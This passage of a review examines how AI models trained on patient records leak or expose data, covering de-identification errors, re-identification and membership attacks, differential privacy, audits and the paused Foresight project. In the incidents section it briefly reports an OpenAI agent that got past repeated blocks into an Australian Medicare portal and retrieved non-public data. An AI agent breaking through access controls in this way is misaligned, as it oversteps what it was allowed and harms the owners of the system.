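Published figures also differ in what they count. In one German study, a language model removed 99.2% of identifying characters from clinical letters, but according to *Morpheus* (2026), this figure covers only the patient's name, date of birth, identification number and address. Dates of care and the names of institutions, which the German study did not count, made up 254 of the 271 identifiers that the *Morpheus* software missed in Greek notes. Accuracy is even less informative, because most words in a note are not identifiers. In one test reported in Aghakasiri and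 colleagues' survey of the field, GPT-4 was 99% accurate but found only 83% of the identifiers.

Even a de-identification system that catches 99% of identifiers leaves 10,000 in a corpus that contains a million. The MIMIC-III summaries that Aghakasiri and colleagues sampled averaged 70 identifying tokens each. If a tool missed 1% of them at random, about half of the summaries would keep at least one (1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real misses cluster in difficult notes, so the true share would be lower. With the same average and miss rate, a collection as large as MIMIC-IV-Note, which has 331,794 summaries, would keep about 230,000 identifying tokens.

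Most of these would be less harmful than a surname, because dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes and a date by itself seldom identifies anyone.

### Identifiers missing from the answer key

Researchers measure how many identifiers a tool misses by comparing its output with a copy of the notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Palacios and colleagues found unmarked identifiers in their own copy.

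They first gave eight language models a prompt listing HIPAA's 18 categories of identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of the 5,322 identifiers in the answer key, and 61 of those were terms specific to the hospital, such as "TCH" for its name or "Mark Wallace Tower" for a building. With a second prompt that named four kinds of local identifier, the model caught 48 of the 61, but it also removed more clinical text by mistake. A third prompt added examples of what to leave alone, which restored some of the lost accuracy and kept most of the gain in identifiers caught.

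The models had also masked 414 items that were not in the answer key, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of the items, which included 22 different terms, and judged all 49 to be identifiers that the annotators had missed. The researchers then marked every occurrence of those terms in the ten notes where the models' output differed most from the answer key. After this correction, the share of identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 found in the ten notes with the first prompt fell from 97% to 85%. With the third prompt, it found 98%.

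The drop would be smaller in ordinary notes, because the researchers chose the ten notes with the most disagreement. They also wrote the improved prompts after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so the gains may not carry over to other hospitals. The study still gives good reason to doubt high scores elsewhere, since a tool gets no penalty for missing an identifier that the annotators also missed.

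The risk these terms pose to patients depends on what an attacker already knows. A building's name adds little for an attacker who knows which hospital the notes came from, but one who doesn't could identify a single child from a specialist clinic, a rare cancer and a date together.

### Whose names the software misses

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine de-identification tools on 16,000 notes, made by inserting names from 16 sets into 100 templates based on real discharge records. The sets differed by gender, popularity, the decade in which the names were popular, and the racial group most associated with the names in American data.

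Eight of the nine tools showed statistically significant differences between racial groups. NeuroNER, one of the most accurate tools overall, found Asian names at a rate about 9 percentage points below its overall rate. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services all did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. On average, the tools recognised rare White names more often than moderately common Asian names. Gender made little difference.

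Names that are also English words, such as the first names An and Cleveland, were the hardest to find. These names did not explain the racial gap, which remained when the researchers used such names for every group they could.

More recent models have narrowed the gap but have not closed it everywhere. In Xiao and colleagues' test, GPT-4 found 98% of names, with almost no difference by race. But when Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on American identifiers, it found 99% of those, 77% of Spanish identifiers and 75% of Bengali ones. Training on identifiers from several languages raised the share above 99%, and BERT found at least 98% even for a language the researchers had left out of the training.

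The gap is fairly easy to fix, but a hospital has to look for it. Otherwise, the names left in its training data will come disproportionately from minority patients. In the study by Knolle and colleagues, minority patients were also overrepresented among those most exposed to membership inference.

### Removing too much

Software also removes words that identify nobody. For example, it might mistake the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname and delete the diagnosis. Aghakasiri and colleagues had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrong removals by each of several tools. On the Alberta letters, 18% of Llama 3.3's wrong removals changed a clinically relevant fact, compared with 3% for a combination of ClinicalBERT and Presidio, Microsoft's free tool. On MIMIC-III, the share ranged from 50% to 89%, depending on the tool. Physicians rated most of these changes as serious.

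Llama did better on the Alberta letters than the percentages suggest. It made 2,404 wrong removals, while the combination made 29,609. If the samples were representative, Llama changed about 430 clinical facts and the combination about 830.

These errors limit how strictly a hospital can set a tool to catch identifiers. A stricter setting leaves fewer names but makes the record less accurate for doctors and models.

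### What the rest of the note reveals

Even perfect removal of identifiers would leave clues to a patient's identity. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, treat identity as the common cause of three kinds of content in a note: identifiers, medical facts, and incidental details such as hobbies. Removing the identifiers leaves the other two. In their example, a note with the birth date and postcode deleted still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area.

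Jiang and colleagues ran Philter, a widely used tool for removing identifiers, on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained a separate BERT model to predict each of six facts: the patient's sex, the part of the city they lived in, their type of insurance, whether their area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. On patients left out of the training, all six models beat random guessing with as few as 1,000 training examples. The model for sex was right more than 99.7% of the time, and the month was the hardest to predict.

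The AUROC for predicting the part of the city was 0.78 with de-identified notes and 0.83 with the original notes. With the diagnosis alone it was 0.59, so the diagnosis is a weak clue to an area that usually has more than a million residents.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated an attack on about 17,000 patients. The attacker uses the six predictions to search a patient database and picks someone at random from those who match. If G is the chance that the real patient is among the matches and m is the number of matches, the chance of success is:

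P(right patient) = G × 1/m

Broader predictions increase G but also increase m, so the researchers tried every combination. The best combination identified 0.34% of patients, about one in 300. Guessing the most common value for each fact would have identified at most 0.0091%, so using the models raised the identification rate about 37-fold.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Safe Harbor does not protect patients adequately now that language models can pick up such patterns, and that perfect de-identification of clinical notes is impossible. They still consider removing identifiers an important defence. They want access rules to become stricter as the risk rises, and hospitals to tell patients that de-identification lowers the risk but does not guarantee anonymity.

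The experiment supports the general point better than it supports the criticism of Safe Harbor. The rule requires hospitals to remove only two of the six facts, the month and the part of the city. Philter, which found 79% of the names in Xiao and colleagues' test, also misses identifiers, so a leftover date or clinic name may have helped the models.

The rate of 0.34% also depends on the size of the database. If the database held ten times as many people, roughly ten times as many would match, and the chance of picking the right one would be about a tenth as high. So the rate can't simply be applied to a whole country, as Jiang and colleagues do when they estimate that more than 800,000 urban Americans could be exposed. But they point out that a real attacker would not pick at random. Someone who searched social media for a pregnant dressage rider could do much better.

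*DIRI* (2024) did better with a different attack, which used a language model to match masked notes from Weill Cornell Medicine, another New York institution, to a database of several thousand patients. The attack identified the patient in 9% of the notes, even after the researchers had masked every identifier that existing tools could find.

### The case for de-identification

If the names had stayed in the notes, anyone could have identified nearly every patient without a model. With the names removed, an attacker using Jiang and colleagues' method would be wrong more than 99% of the time and couldn't tell which guesses were right.

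Hallaj and colleagues consider it very unlikely that outsiders will re-identify patients, because they would need to link the records to a source that contains names. They also consider this risk smaller than that of a break-in at a hospital or insurer, whose files already contain names. Jiang and colleagues' attack requires labelled notes to train on and a database that lists when each person visited the hospital. An insurer might have such a database, but a curious neighbour would not.

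The best-known re-identifications were demonstrations by researchers. Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by linking a dataset without names to public records, which helped to shape Safe Harbor. According to Palacios and colleagues, Sweeney later used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to hospital records from Washington State. The records omitted names and addresses but included the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending doctor.

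The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that malicious re-identification is rare. An insurer or a former partner who identified someone would have no reason to announce it, and the patient might never find out. The Washington result also shows that the risk is much higher for a person whose accident was in the newspaper than for someone with an ordinary illness.

### Models trained on de-identified records

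De-identification should work best against an attacker who prompts a model with a patient's name to get a diagnosis, because a model can't link a name to a diagnosis if the name was not in its training data. Ronaghi and colleagues found the large leak when the prompt contained the details on an appointment reminder. Safe Harbor removes the patient's name, date of birth and visit date, so an attacker who entered them would be prompting the model with details that were not in its training data. Training the same model on a de-identified copy of the same notes and repeating the attack would test this directly.

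Missed names weaken this protection. Suppose each patient has 14 notes, as in that study, each note mentions the patient's name once, and the software misses 1% of the mentions at random. About 13% of patients, or roughly 3,500 of the 26,948, would then have their name left in at least one note. When clinicians copy passages from earlier notes, software that misses a name in a passage will probably miss it in every copy. Fewer patients would then be affected, but their names would appear repeatedly in the training data, which makes memorisation more likely.

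De-identification does much less to stop a model from memorising a distinctive medical history. Me-LLaMA reproduced long passages of MIMIC-III even though that dataset has no real names. Models trained on coded records are given no names, but the order of a patient's codes can still be unique. Someone who knows enough of a patient's history can use it as a prompt in place of the name, though this takes much more than an acquaintance usually knows.

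Membership inference does not need names, because the attacker already has the record. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) showed that the attack still works on a classifier trained on de-identified notes. Mireshghallah and colleagues' attack on ClinicalBERT also succeeded on notes without real names, but it was stronger when the notes included names, so removing names helps somewhat.

If a model reproduces a passage from a de-identified note, the attacker still has to work out which patient it describes, and the methods of Jiang and colleagues or *DIRI* could help with that. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals protect a model trained on de-identified notes as carefully as the notes themselves.

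## Which safeguards reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee, but it can make models trained on patient records much less accurate. Other measures, such as removing repeated text or limiting who can query a model, usually have smaller drawbacks, but each stops only some attacks and none provides a guarantee.

### What differential privacy guarantees

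Training involves chance, so a hospital that trains a model twice on the same records gets two different models. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, give this definition:

Pr[ M(D) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ O ] + δ

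Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and O is any set of possible outcomes. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, which developers usually keep below one divided by the number of records.

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including one record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely (leaving δ aside). Suppose a hospital trains a model with ε = 1 and without the bus driver's record, and there is a 1% chance that the model would produce text saying she drinks heavily, as a plausible guess. If the hospital includes her record, that chance is at most about 2.7%.

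The same factor caps the likelihood ratio in a membership attack. For the invented blood test in section 3, the ratio was 27, which raised a 1% chance of membership to 21%. Differential privacy would limit that rise as follows:

| Epsilon | Largest possible factor | A 1% chance of membership becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 403 | 80% |
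| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well, so people disagree about which values are acceptable. Cynthia Dwork, who helped to invent differential privacy, suggested values between 0.01 and about 1.1, according to *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026). *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) defends values of 10 to 15 for health care, because values below 1 typically make complex risk models no better than guessing. It cites Apple's keyboard, at about 8, and the 2020 US census, at about 17. Its own model uses 13.4, which allows a factor of about 660,000. The paper justifies this value by its aim of stopping a server from rebuilding exact records, which is harder than detecting membership. At that value, the formula guarantees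 almost no protection against membership detection, so patients who worry about it have to rely on attackers being weak.

### How private training works

The usual method is called DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in four steps:

1. Pick a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one, instead of a single gradient for the whole batch.
2. Shrink any gradient g that is longer than a fixed limit C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
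3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and use the average to update the weights.
4. Record how much of the total ε this step has used, and stop when the budget runs out.

If C, the maximum gradient length, is 1, the software shrinks a patient's gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5, stays as it is. The software then sums the batch's gradients and adds noise with a typical size of 1 to each number in the total. No patient can change the total by more than 1, so the noise hides whether she was in the batch. A pattern that 100 patients share can change it by up to 100, so the model can still learn it.

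Computing the separate gradients slows training. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), private training took 2,012 seconds, compared with 486 seconds for non-private training. The AUROC fell only from 0.898 to 0.896, but the paper warns that the loss in performance is easy to miss with a single measure.

Noise also does more damage when a model has more weights to train, because the software adds it to each one. Many developers therefore use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

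### Protecting a record or a patient

Differential privacy's guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. Patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had 14 notes each on average. If each note is a record and ε = 1, including or leaving out all 14 of a patient's notes could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^14, or about 1.2 million.

Protecting each patient rather than each record also makes a large difference in practice. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the larger with 1.8 million patients. They trained 200 models for each setting, each on a random half of the patients, and tested whether including a patient's earlier ECGs in training changed the predictions for that patient's later ECGs. When they protected each ECG with ε = 1, the predictions still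 changed for a substantial share of later ECGs. When they protected each patient, they found at most two affected ECGs in the smaller collection and none in the larger one, even at ε = 1,000. At that very weak setting, however, the models trained on the smaller collection still leaked information about 74,070 of their training ECGs.

The study also found a medical reason for hospitals to limit memorisation. A model trained without differential privacy on a patient's earlier, healthy records was more likely to miss a new condition when that patient returned, though the number of missed diagnoses in the simulation was modest.

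To protect patients, Knolle and colleagues kept only each patient's latest ECG, which cut the smaller collection from 475,512 training records to 146,332, so part of the accuracy they lost came from discarding data. A developer can instead merge a patient's reports into one record, or combine the gradients from all of a patient's records before limiting their size. Even then, the guarantee weakens if a database lists the same person twice, or if the data include relatives with similar inherited traits.

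### What private training costs in accuracy

Early results on hospital data were poor. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, trained models on 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III to predict death, long stays and the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. A neural network's AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.79 to 0.59 even with noise so slight that ε was about 159,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. With strong differential privacy, the network did little better than guessing.

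Language models start from weights trained on general text, which should help with private training. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared several methods for assigning the 50 most common diagnosis codes to 44,778 MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted codes that are right with the share of true codes found. At ε = 2, the best method was to train a small language model privately. At ε = 6, it was distillation, in which two larger private models write artificial notes and label them, and the small model learns only from those. Distillation took 38 to 49 hours, compared with 3 hours for ordinary LoRA training.

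Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller loss in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*. They fine-tuned three compact language models on 20,883 chest X-ray reports from Boston to detect 14 kinds of finding.

| Task | Measure | Without differential privacy | With it | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, neural network | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Death in intensive care, logistic regression | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
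| Diagnosis codes, private training | F1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Diagnosis codes, distillation | F1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 6 |
| Findings in X-ray reports | Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that strong privacy and good clinical performance are compatible. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) reviewed health-care applications in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* and conclude that stronger protection often degrades clinical performance substantially and can make a model unsuitable for critical tasks.

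The X-ray result supports the optimists less than it appears to. The 0.90 comes from LoRA, and ordinary training of all the weights reached 0.96. The weighted F1 also counts correct predictions that a finding is absent, and most findings are absent from most reports. The labels came from another language model trained on reports from the same hospital, so the task was partly to imitate that model.

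The stated ε is also doubtful. The paper gives the noise as 1.25/ε times the limit C, so the multiplier is 0.125 at ε = 10. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.1 and calculated an ε above 150,000. The two studies differ in data and number of training steps, but if Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained with the formula as printed, their true ε was probably far above 10.

The review by Mohammadi and colleagues lists studies of coded and tabular records that differ on how much performance recovers when privacy is loosened. In one study of artificial health records, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.66 at ε = 1 and was only 0.68 at ε = 10. In another study, of tabular data, it fell from 0.98 to 0.70 at ε = 1 but recovered to 0.92 at ε = 10. Models trained on chest X-rays lose less performance when noise is added. In one set of experiments, the AUROC went from 0.90 without privacy to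 0.87 at ε = 7.9 and 0.84 at ε = 0.5.

Starting from a model pretrained on related data reduces the performance lost to differential privacy. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), private X-ray models with ε of at most 1 had an AUROC of 0.52 on one hospital's images when training began from random weights, and 0.84 when it began from a model pretrained on other chest X-rays. But the ε covers only patients whose data is used after pretraining. If a hospital pretrains on other patients' records without protection, the model may leak those records instead.

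Differential privacy can reduce accuracy only slightly when findings are common, ε is relaxed and the model is well pretrained. The loss remains large for rare outcomes and for ε near 1, yet patients with rare conditions most need the protection. The noise hides a pattern that only two or three patients share, and clipping shrinks their unusual gradients most. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between ethnic groups did not widen significantly, probably because the models had become so poor for everyone. But the records of Black patients in the training data lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients. Most of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed did not examine such differences.

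Knolle told Physics World (2026) that few hospitals have adopted differential privacy. Zhong, Li and colleagues reviewed 464 studies that used identifiable patient information with language models in *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2025). Researchers reported no protective measure in 178 of the studies, and nearly all the others relied on de-identification or anonymisation. Most of the studies used existing models without training them, so differential privacy would not have applied, but 108 involved fine-tuning or building a model.

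### Repeated text, early stopping and the choice of model

There is good reason to think that copy-forward helps a model memorise (Section 5), so developers could delete repeated passages before training. They would keep the first copy in each patient's chart and drop later ones, including those that were lightly edited. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from what models copied and not from comparing clinical models trained with and without the repeats. Deletion would probably help only in part, because most of the revealing, patient-specific passages that Ronaghi and colleagues' model copied had no second copy.

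Deleting repeated text also removes information. A diagnosis that doctors carry forward for years is usually still relevant, and a model trained on a single mention may give it too little weight. Ronaghi and colleagues cite research showing that redundancy in notes can substantially affect clinical language models, so a hospital should check the model's accuracy after removing repeats.

Stopping training when the error on held-out patients is lowest does not reduce accuracy, because further training makes the model worse for new patients. Knolle and colleagues did this for their ECG, X-ray and emergency-department models, and still found that patients' earlier records had changed predictions in every dataset. In the Yale experiment in section 5, copying had already risen well before the best stopping point. A developer who wants less memorisation has to stop earlier and accept a less accurate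 model.

The type of model can affect memorisation more than the length of training does. On emergency-department records, Knolle and colleagues compared a neural network with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. Both had an AUROC of 0.83. Including a patient's earlier records in the training data significantly changed the random forest's predictions for 93.5% of those records and 2.25% of the patient's later ones. For the neural network, the figures were 3.6% and 0.12%. A hospital using the random forest could have reduced memorisation by switching to the neural network, with almost no loss of accuracy.

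LoRA alone gives some protection because it trains fewer weights. In Dufour and Duncan's test, a membership attack on the model trained with LoRA and no noise had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 for the private models. The attack was simple, using five summary figures from each model's output, so a stronger one might find more leakage in either kind of model.

### Access limits and output filters

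Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, distinguish models that stay inside a health system from models that developers release publicly, through a web page, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Keeping a model inside the hospital excludes most outsiders, but other hospitals can't benefit from it. Developers who release a model through a web page or programming interface can see queries, limit their number and close accounts, but they can't do any of this with downloadable weights.

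Local use doesn't remove the risk of accidental leaks. In one scenario that Tonekaboni and colleagues describe, a company has fine-tuned a note-writing tool on discharge summaries that still contain identifiers. A doctor who is authorized to use the tool starts typing a cardiology follow-up for one patient and accepts a suggestion that contains another patient's name and phone number.

Query limits work against attacks that need many queries. The sensitivity test in section 4 took hundreds of continuations per patient, which a hospital could notice. But a jealous partner who has the patient's appointment reminder might need only one prompt. Monitoring can still help in that case if the software flags prompts about patients the user isn't treating, much as some hospitals check who has opened a chart.

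*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes a defence for models that return probabilities, in which the developer rounds or hides them. Rounding removes only faint signals that a patient's record was in the training data. In the blood-test example, the models gave 73% without the patient's record and 92% with it, and rounding to the nearest ten would still leave 70% and 90%. Showing only the final diagnosis removes more of the signal, but doctors lose a useful indication of how sure the model is.

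Aroua and colleagues describe filters, built with products such as Nvidia's NeMo, that scan prompts and replies for identifiers and block or rewrite them. Such a filter would catch the stray phone number in the cardiology note. It would miss a reply that attributes HIV to a patient whose name the attacker typed in, because the reply need not contain an identifier. A stricter filter could block every sensitive diagnosis, but the tool would then be of little use to doctors who need to include HIV in a patient's discharge summary.

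### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing a patient's influence from a model already trained on her record, for example after she withdraws consent. Retraining the model from scratch without the record is certain to work. To save computation, a developer can split the patients into ten groups at the start, train one model on each group and average their predictions. When a patient withdraws, only one of the ten models needs retraining. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the data, a drawback that matters most for rare diseases.

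Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead, for instance by briefly training the model to do worse on the patient's record. It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because the proper check compares the adjusted model with models that never trained on the patient, which takes the same repeated training as the likelihood-ratio attack. Overdoing the adjustment creates a new leak, since unusually poor performance on one person's record also reveals that the record was in the training data. Someone who has both the old and new versions of the model could compare them and work out whose record the developer removed. Unlearning also has no effect on copies that other people have already downloaded.

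A model trained with patient-level differential privacy and a small ε has little to unlearn about any one patient, because training without her data would have produced the same model with nearly the same probability.

### Synthetic records

A hospital can give researchers artificial records instead of a model or the real records. It trains a generator on real patients' records, then uses it to produce records of invented patients with similar statistics. For structured records, the generator may be a language model that writes one visit after another, or a network that turns random numbers into plausible measurements. Like any other model, the generator can memorise its training data, so an invented patient may be a near-copy of a real one.

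An attacker who has a real patient's record can check whether a generator's artificial records lie unusually close to it, which would suggest that the generator was trained on that record. Zhumagambetov and colleagues ran such membership attacks on four generators trained on MIMIC-IV, using 21,057 intensive-care stays. They also tried an attack that used records from another database, eICU, as an outsider might. The attacks were ineffective when the generators had enough training data. The researchers argue that differential privacy would therefore make the data less useful without improving privacy.

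That conclusion holds for the attacks they ran and their data, which covered nine series from general intensive care, such as heart rate, temperature and blood glucose, plus a few personal details such as age and race. Diagnosis codes single people out far more easily, and a small clinic for a rare disease may have too few patients to be safe. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* also found that membership attacks performed close to chance overall, but some artificial records lay much closer to real ones than others. It notes that such tests can't rule out stronger future attacks, whereas differential privacy can.

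Some ways of generating artificial notes keep them closer to real ones. In *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Ive, Viani and colleagues trained a generator on discharge summaries from 24,273 patients of a London mental health trust. It wrote each new paragraph from key phrases in a real one and details such as the patient's diagnosis, age and sex. Classifiers trained on the artificial notes did about as well as those trained on real notes.

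Ive and colleagues tested for memorisation with rare phrases from the training notes. Of the rare two-word phrases, 40% were in the key phrases supplied to the generator and 48% appeared in its output, so they concluded that it had restored only 8% from memory. The gap was wider for rare five-word phrases, with fewer than 1% in the input and 29% in the output. The generator could have produced some of these by joining shorter key phrases with ordinary words. Still, a five-word phrase reveals more than a two-word one, and the key phrases come from real patients. The researchers considered the risk low and suggested filtering out key phrases about rare diseases, religion or sexuality before generation.

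If the generator is differentially private, the guarantee covers everything it writes, because no later computation on its output can weaken the protection. But the notes may be of little use. When Dufour and Duncan trained a classifier on notes from a private generator, its F1 stayed near 0.22 at every ε from 2 to 6, less than half the score without differential privacy.

### What an audit certifies

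Before release, a developer can attack its own model to test for leakage. Auditors mostly use the membership attacks described in section 3. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), the success of membership attacks also bounds the success of other attacks, because an attack that recovers a patient's record from the model's memory also shows that the record was in the training data. The bound doesn't cover what someone can infer about patients in general from medical patterns.

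An audit measures only the leakage that its attack can detect. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the standard attack with shadow models can substantially underestimate leakage, so an audit that uses it may too. An audit therefore gives a lower limit on leakage, while differential privacy gives an upper limit. The two limits can be far apart. Dufour and Duncan's private models at ε = 6 looked perfectly safe in their audit, but the guarantee alone would allow an attacker's odds to rise 403-fold.

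An audit can also miss leaks if it tests too few patients. If an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen training patients and finds no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. In a training set of 228,508 patients, like Stibbe and colleagues', that would be nearly 700 people. Testing everyone avoids this problem but takes far more computation. Knolle and colleagues needed about 1,070 hours on a graphics processor to train 200 comparison models on the larger ECG collection, each with only 14 million weights.

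Auditors also have to decide what counts as passing. In their 2025 study of EHR foundation models, Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed that a model should fail if any prompt that reveals membership also singles out one person. The rule is sensible for de-identified data, where detecting membership may not identify anyone, but the result depends on which prompts the auditor tries. An auditor who tested only names and ages would have passed the family-practice model that disclosed abortions when the prompt included the details from an appointment reminder.

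Passing a privacy audit applies only to the version of the model that was tested and the way it was used. If a developer tested a model behind an interface that shows only diagnoses, the result doesn't show whether publishing its weights would be safe. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own notes, it adds patients the first audit didn't cover, and it needs to rerun the tests with their records.

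## Have models in use leaked patient data, and does the law treat a model as patient data?

The model leaks described in the previous sections come from tests in which researchers deliberately attacked models. Recent incidents involving AI and patient data are of other kinds, though people sometimes count them as model leaks. The law is less settled. In Europe, a trained model can count as personal data, depending on how hard it is to extract patients' information from it. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, has no specific rule for trained models.

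### Incidents that are not leaks from a model

An observed leak would be a deployed model giving a user patient information that it had kept from its training data. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that people it did not name had entered patients' information into AI tools for radiology research without the patients' permission. According to Stempniak, in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, the information included medical record numbers, dates, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no names or addresses. Weill Cornell found no evidence that unauthorised people had seen it, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. The incident involved information that staff put into the tools, not information that a model gave out. A model could leak it later only if the company behind a tool kept the data and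 trained on it.

Armitage (2026), in *Physicians for AI Safety*, describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past repeated blocks and into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. It retrieved some non-public information, but apparently nothing about individuals. The agent got this information by breaking into the portal, not from its training data.

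An incident register run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrongly classes the membership inference study by Knolle and colleagues as an incident with realised harm. The researchers attacked models to measure the risk, using research datasets whose records they already had. They showed that an outsider could find out whether a patient's data was used to train a model, but no outsider did so, and no insurer or employer learned anything about a patient. The register's entry, OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*, bases the classification on the success of the attacks. An AI system wrote that reasoning, and the OECD notes that the register does not represent its official views.

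Finding few cases would be only weak evidence that models in use don't leak. A stolen database usually leaves traces, such as a login from a strange address or files for sale. When a model writes a true sentence about a patient, it leaves no unusual trace. The reader may assume the model made the sentence up, and the patient is unlikely to hear of it.

### Foresight

The largest dispute over a model trained on patient records, by number of patients, concerned Foresight and arose without any reported leak. Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's coded history, much like the EHR foundation models in section 4. Researchers at University College London and King's College London wanted it to forecast events such as heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, so the health service could step in earlier. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case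 study*, they trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The online magazine DESIblitz reported that they started from Meta's language model Llama 2. An earlier version had run at two London hospital trusts, according to King's College London.

The project's backers publicised the model in May 2025, and family doctors (GPs) soon objected. Some of the data came from GP records that the health service had collected for Covid-19 research. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that anyone was using these records to train an AI model, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Their joint IT committee told NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" and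 questioned whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. By 4 June NHS England had paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

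The GPs' complaint was about permission, and it would apply even if Foresight had memorised no patient data. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the RCGP argued that patients must be able to trust that their data won't be used beyond what they agreed to.

medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, went further in a complaint to the ICO in July. In medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it argues that the training data was personal data all along. By its account, NHS England replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but left every other field alone. A woman who has given birth three times would still have the dates of those births in her record, and they are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knew the dates could find the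 rest of her history. The Australian billing records in section 2 were open to the same kind of search, even after officials had shifted the dates. medConfidential also complains that the project never assessed how it would show that the model holds no personal data.

The developers and their backers defend the project mainly by pointing to controls on access to the data and the model. NHS England keeps both inside its Secure Data Environment, a computing platform that only approved researchers can enter, and nothing leaves it without oversight. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model. The backers also say, in the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, that members of the public helped to approve the project, and that the model needs the whole population's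 records to make fair predictions for every group and for rare conditions.

The locked environment limits the attacks in the earlier sections to approved researchers and anyone who breaks in, and even medConfidential accepts that the model is still under NHS England's control. But the environment doesn't make the records anonymous, and it protects patients only while the model stays there. NHS England says it wants Foresight to help clinicians and planners. If thousands of them could query it, it would matter much more whether the model had memorised any patient's records. The public documents don't include a test for memorisation.

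The critics have a stronger case on how the project got its approval. NHS England described the process as rigorous, but medConfidential searched the minutes of the advisory groups that are supposed to review uses of GP data and found no mention of Foresight. According to the complaint, NHS England then stopped letting Health Data Research UK, a charity, approve projects itself. When the advisory group looked at the projects still waiting to start, it did not support most of them.

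NHS England's page on Foresight still described the project as "currently paused" when last edited on 14 July 2025. Neither NHS England nor the universities appear to have announced a restart or the outcome of the review since then. In September 2025 the ICO partly refused a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model, and its log entry, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), gives no finding on the complaint. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential claims that a flagship project's own preprint, apparently Foresight's, contains no evidence that the model succeeded.

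### Who may have the weights

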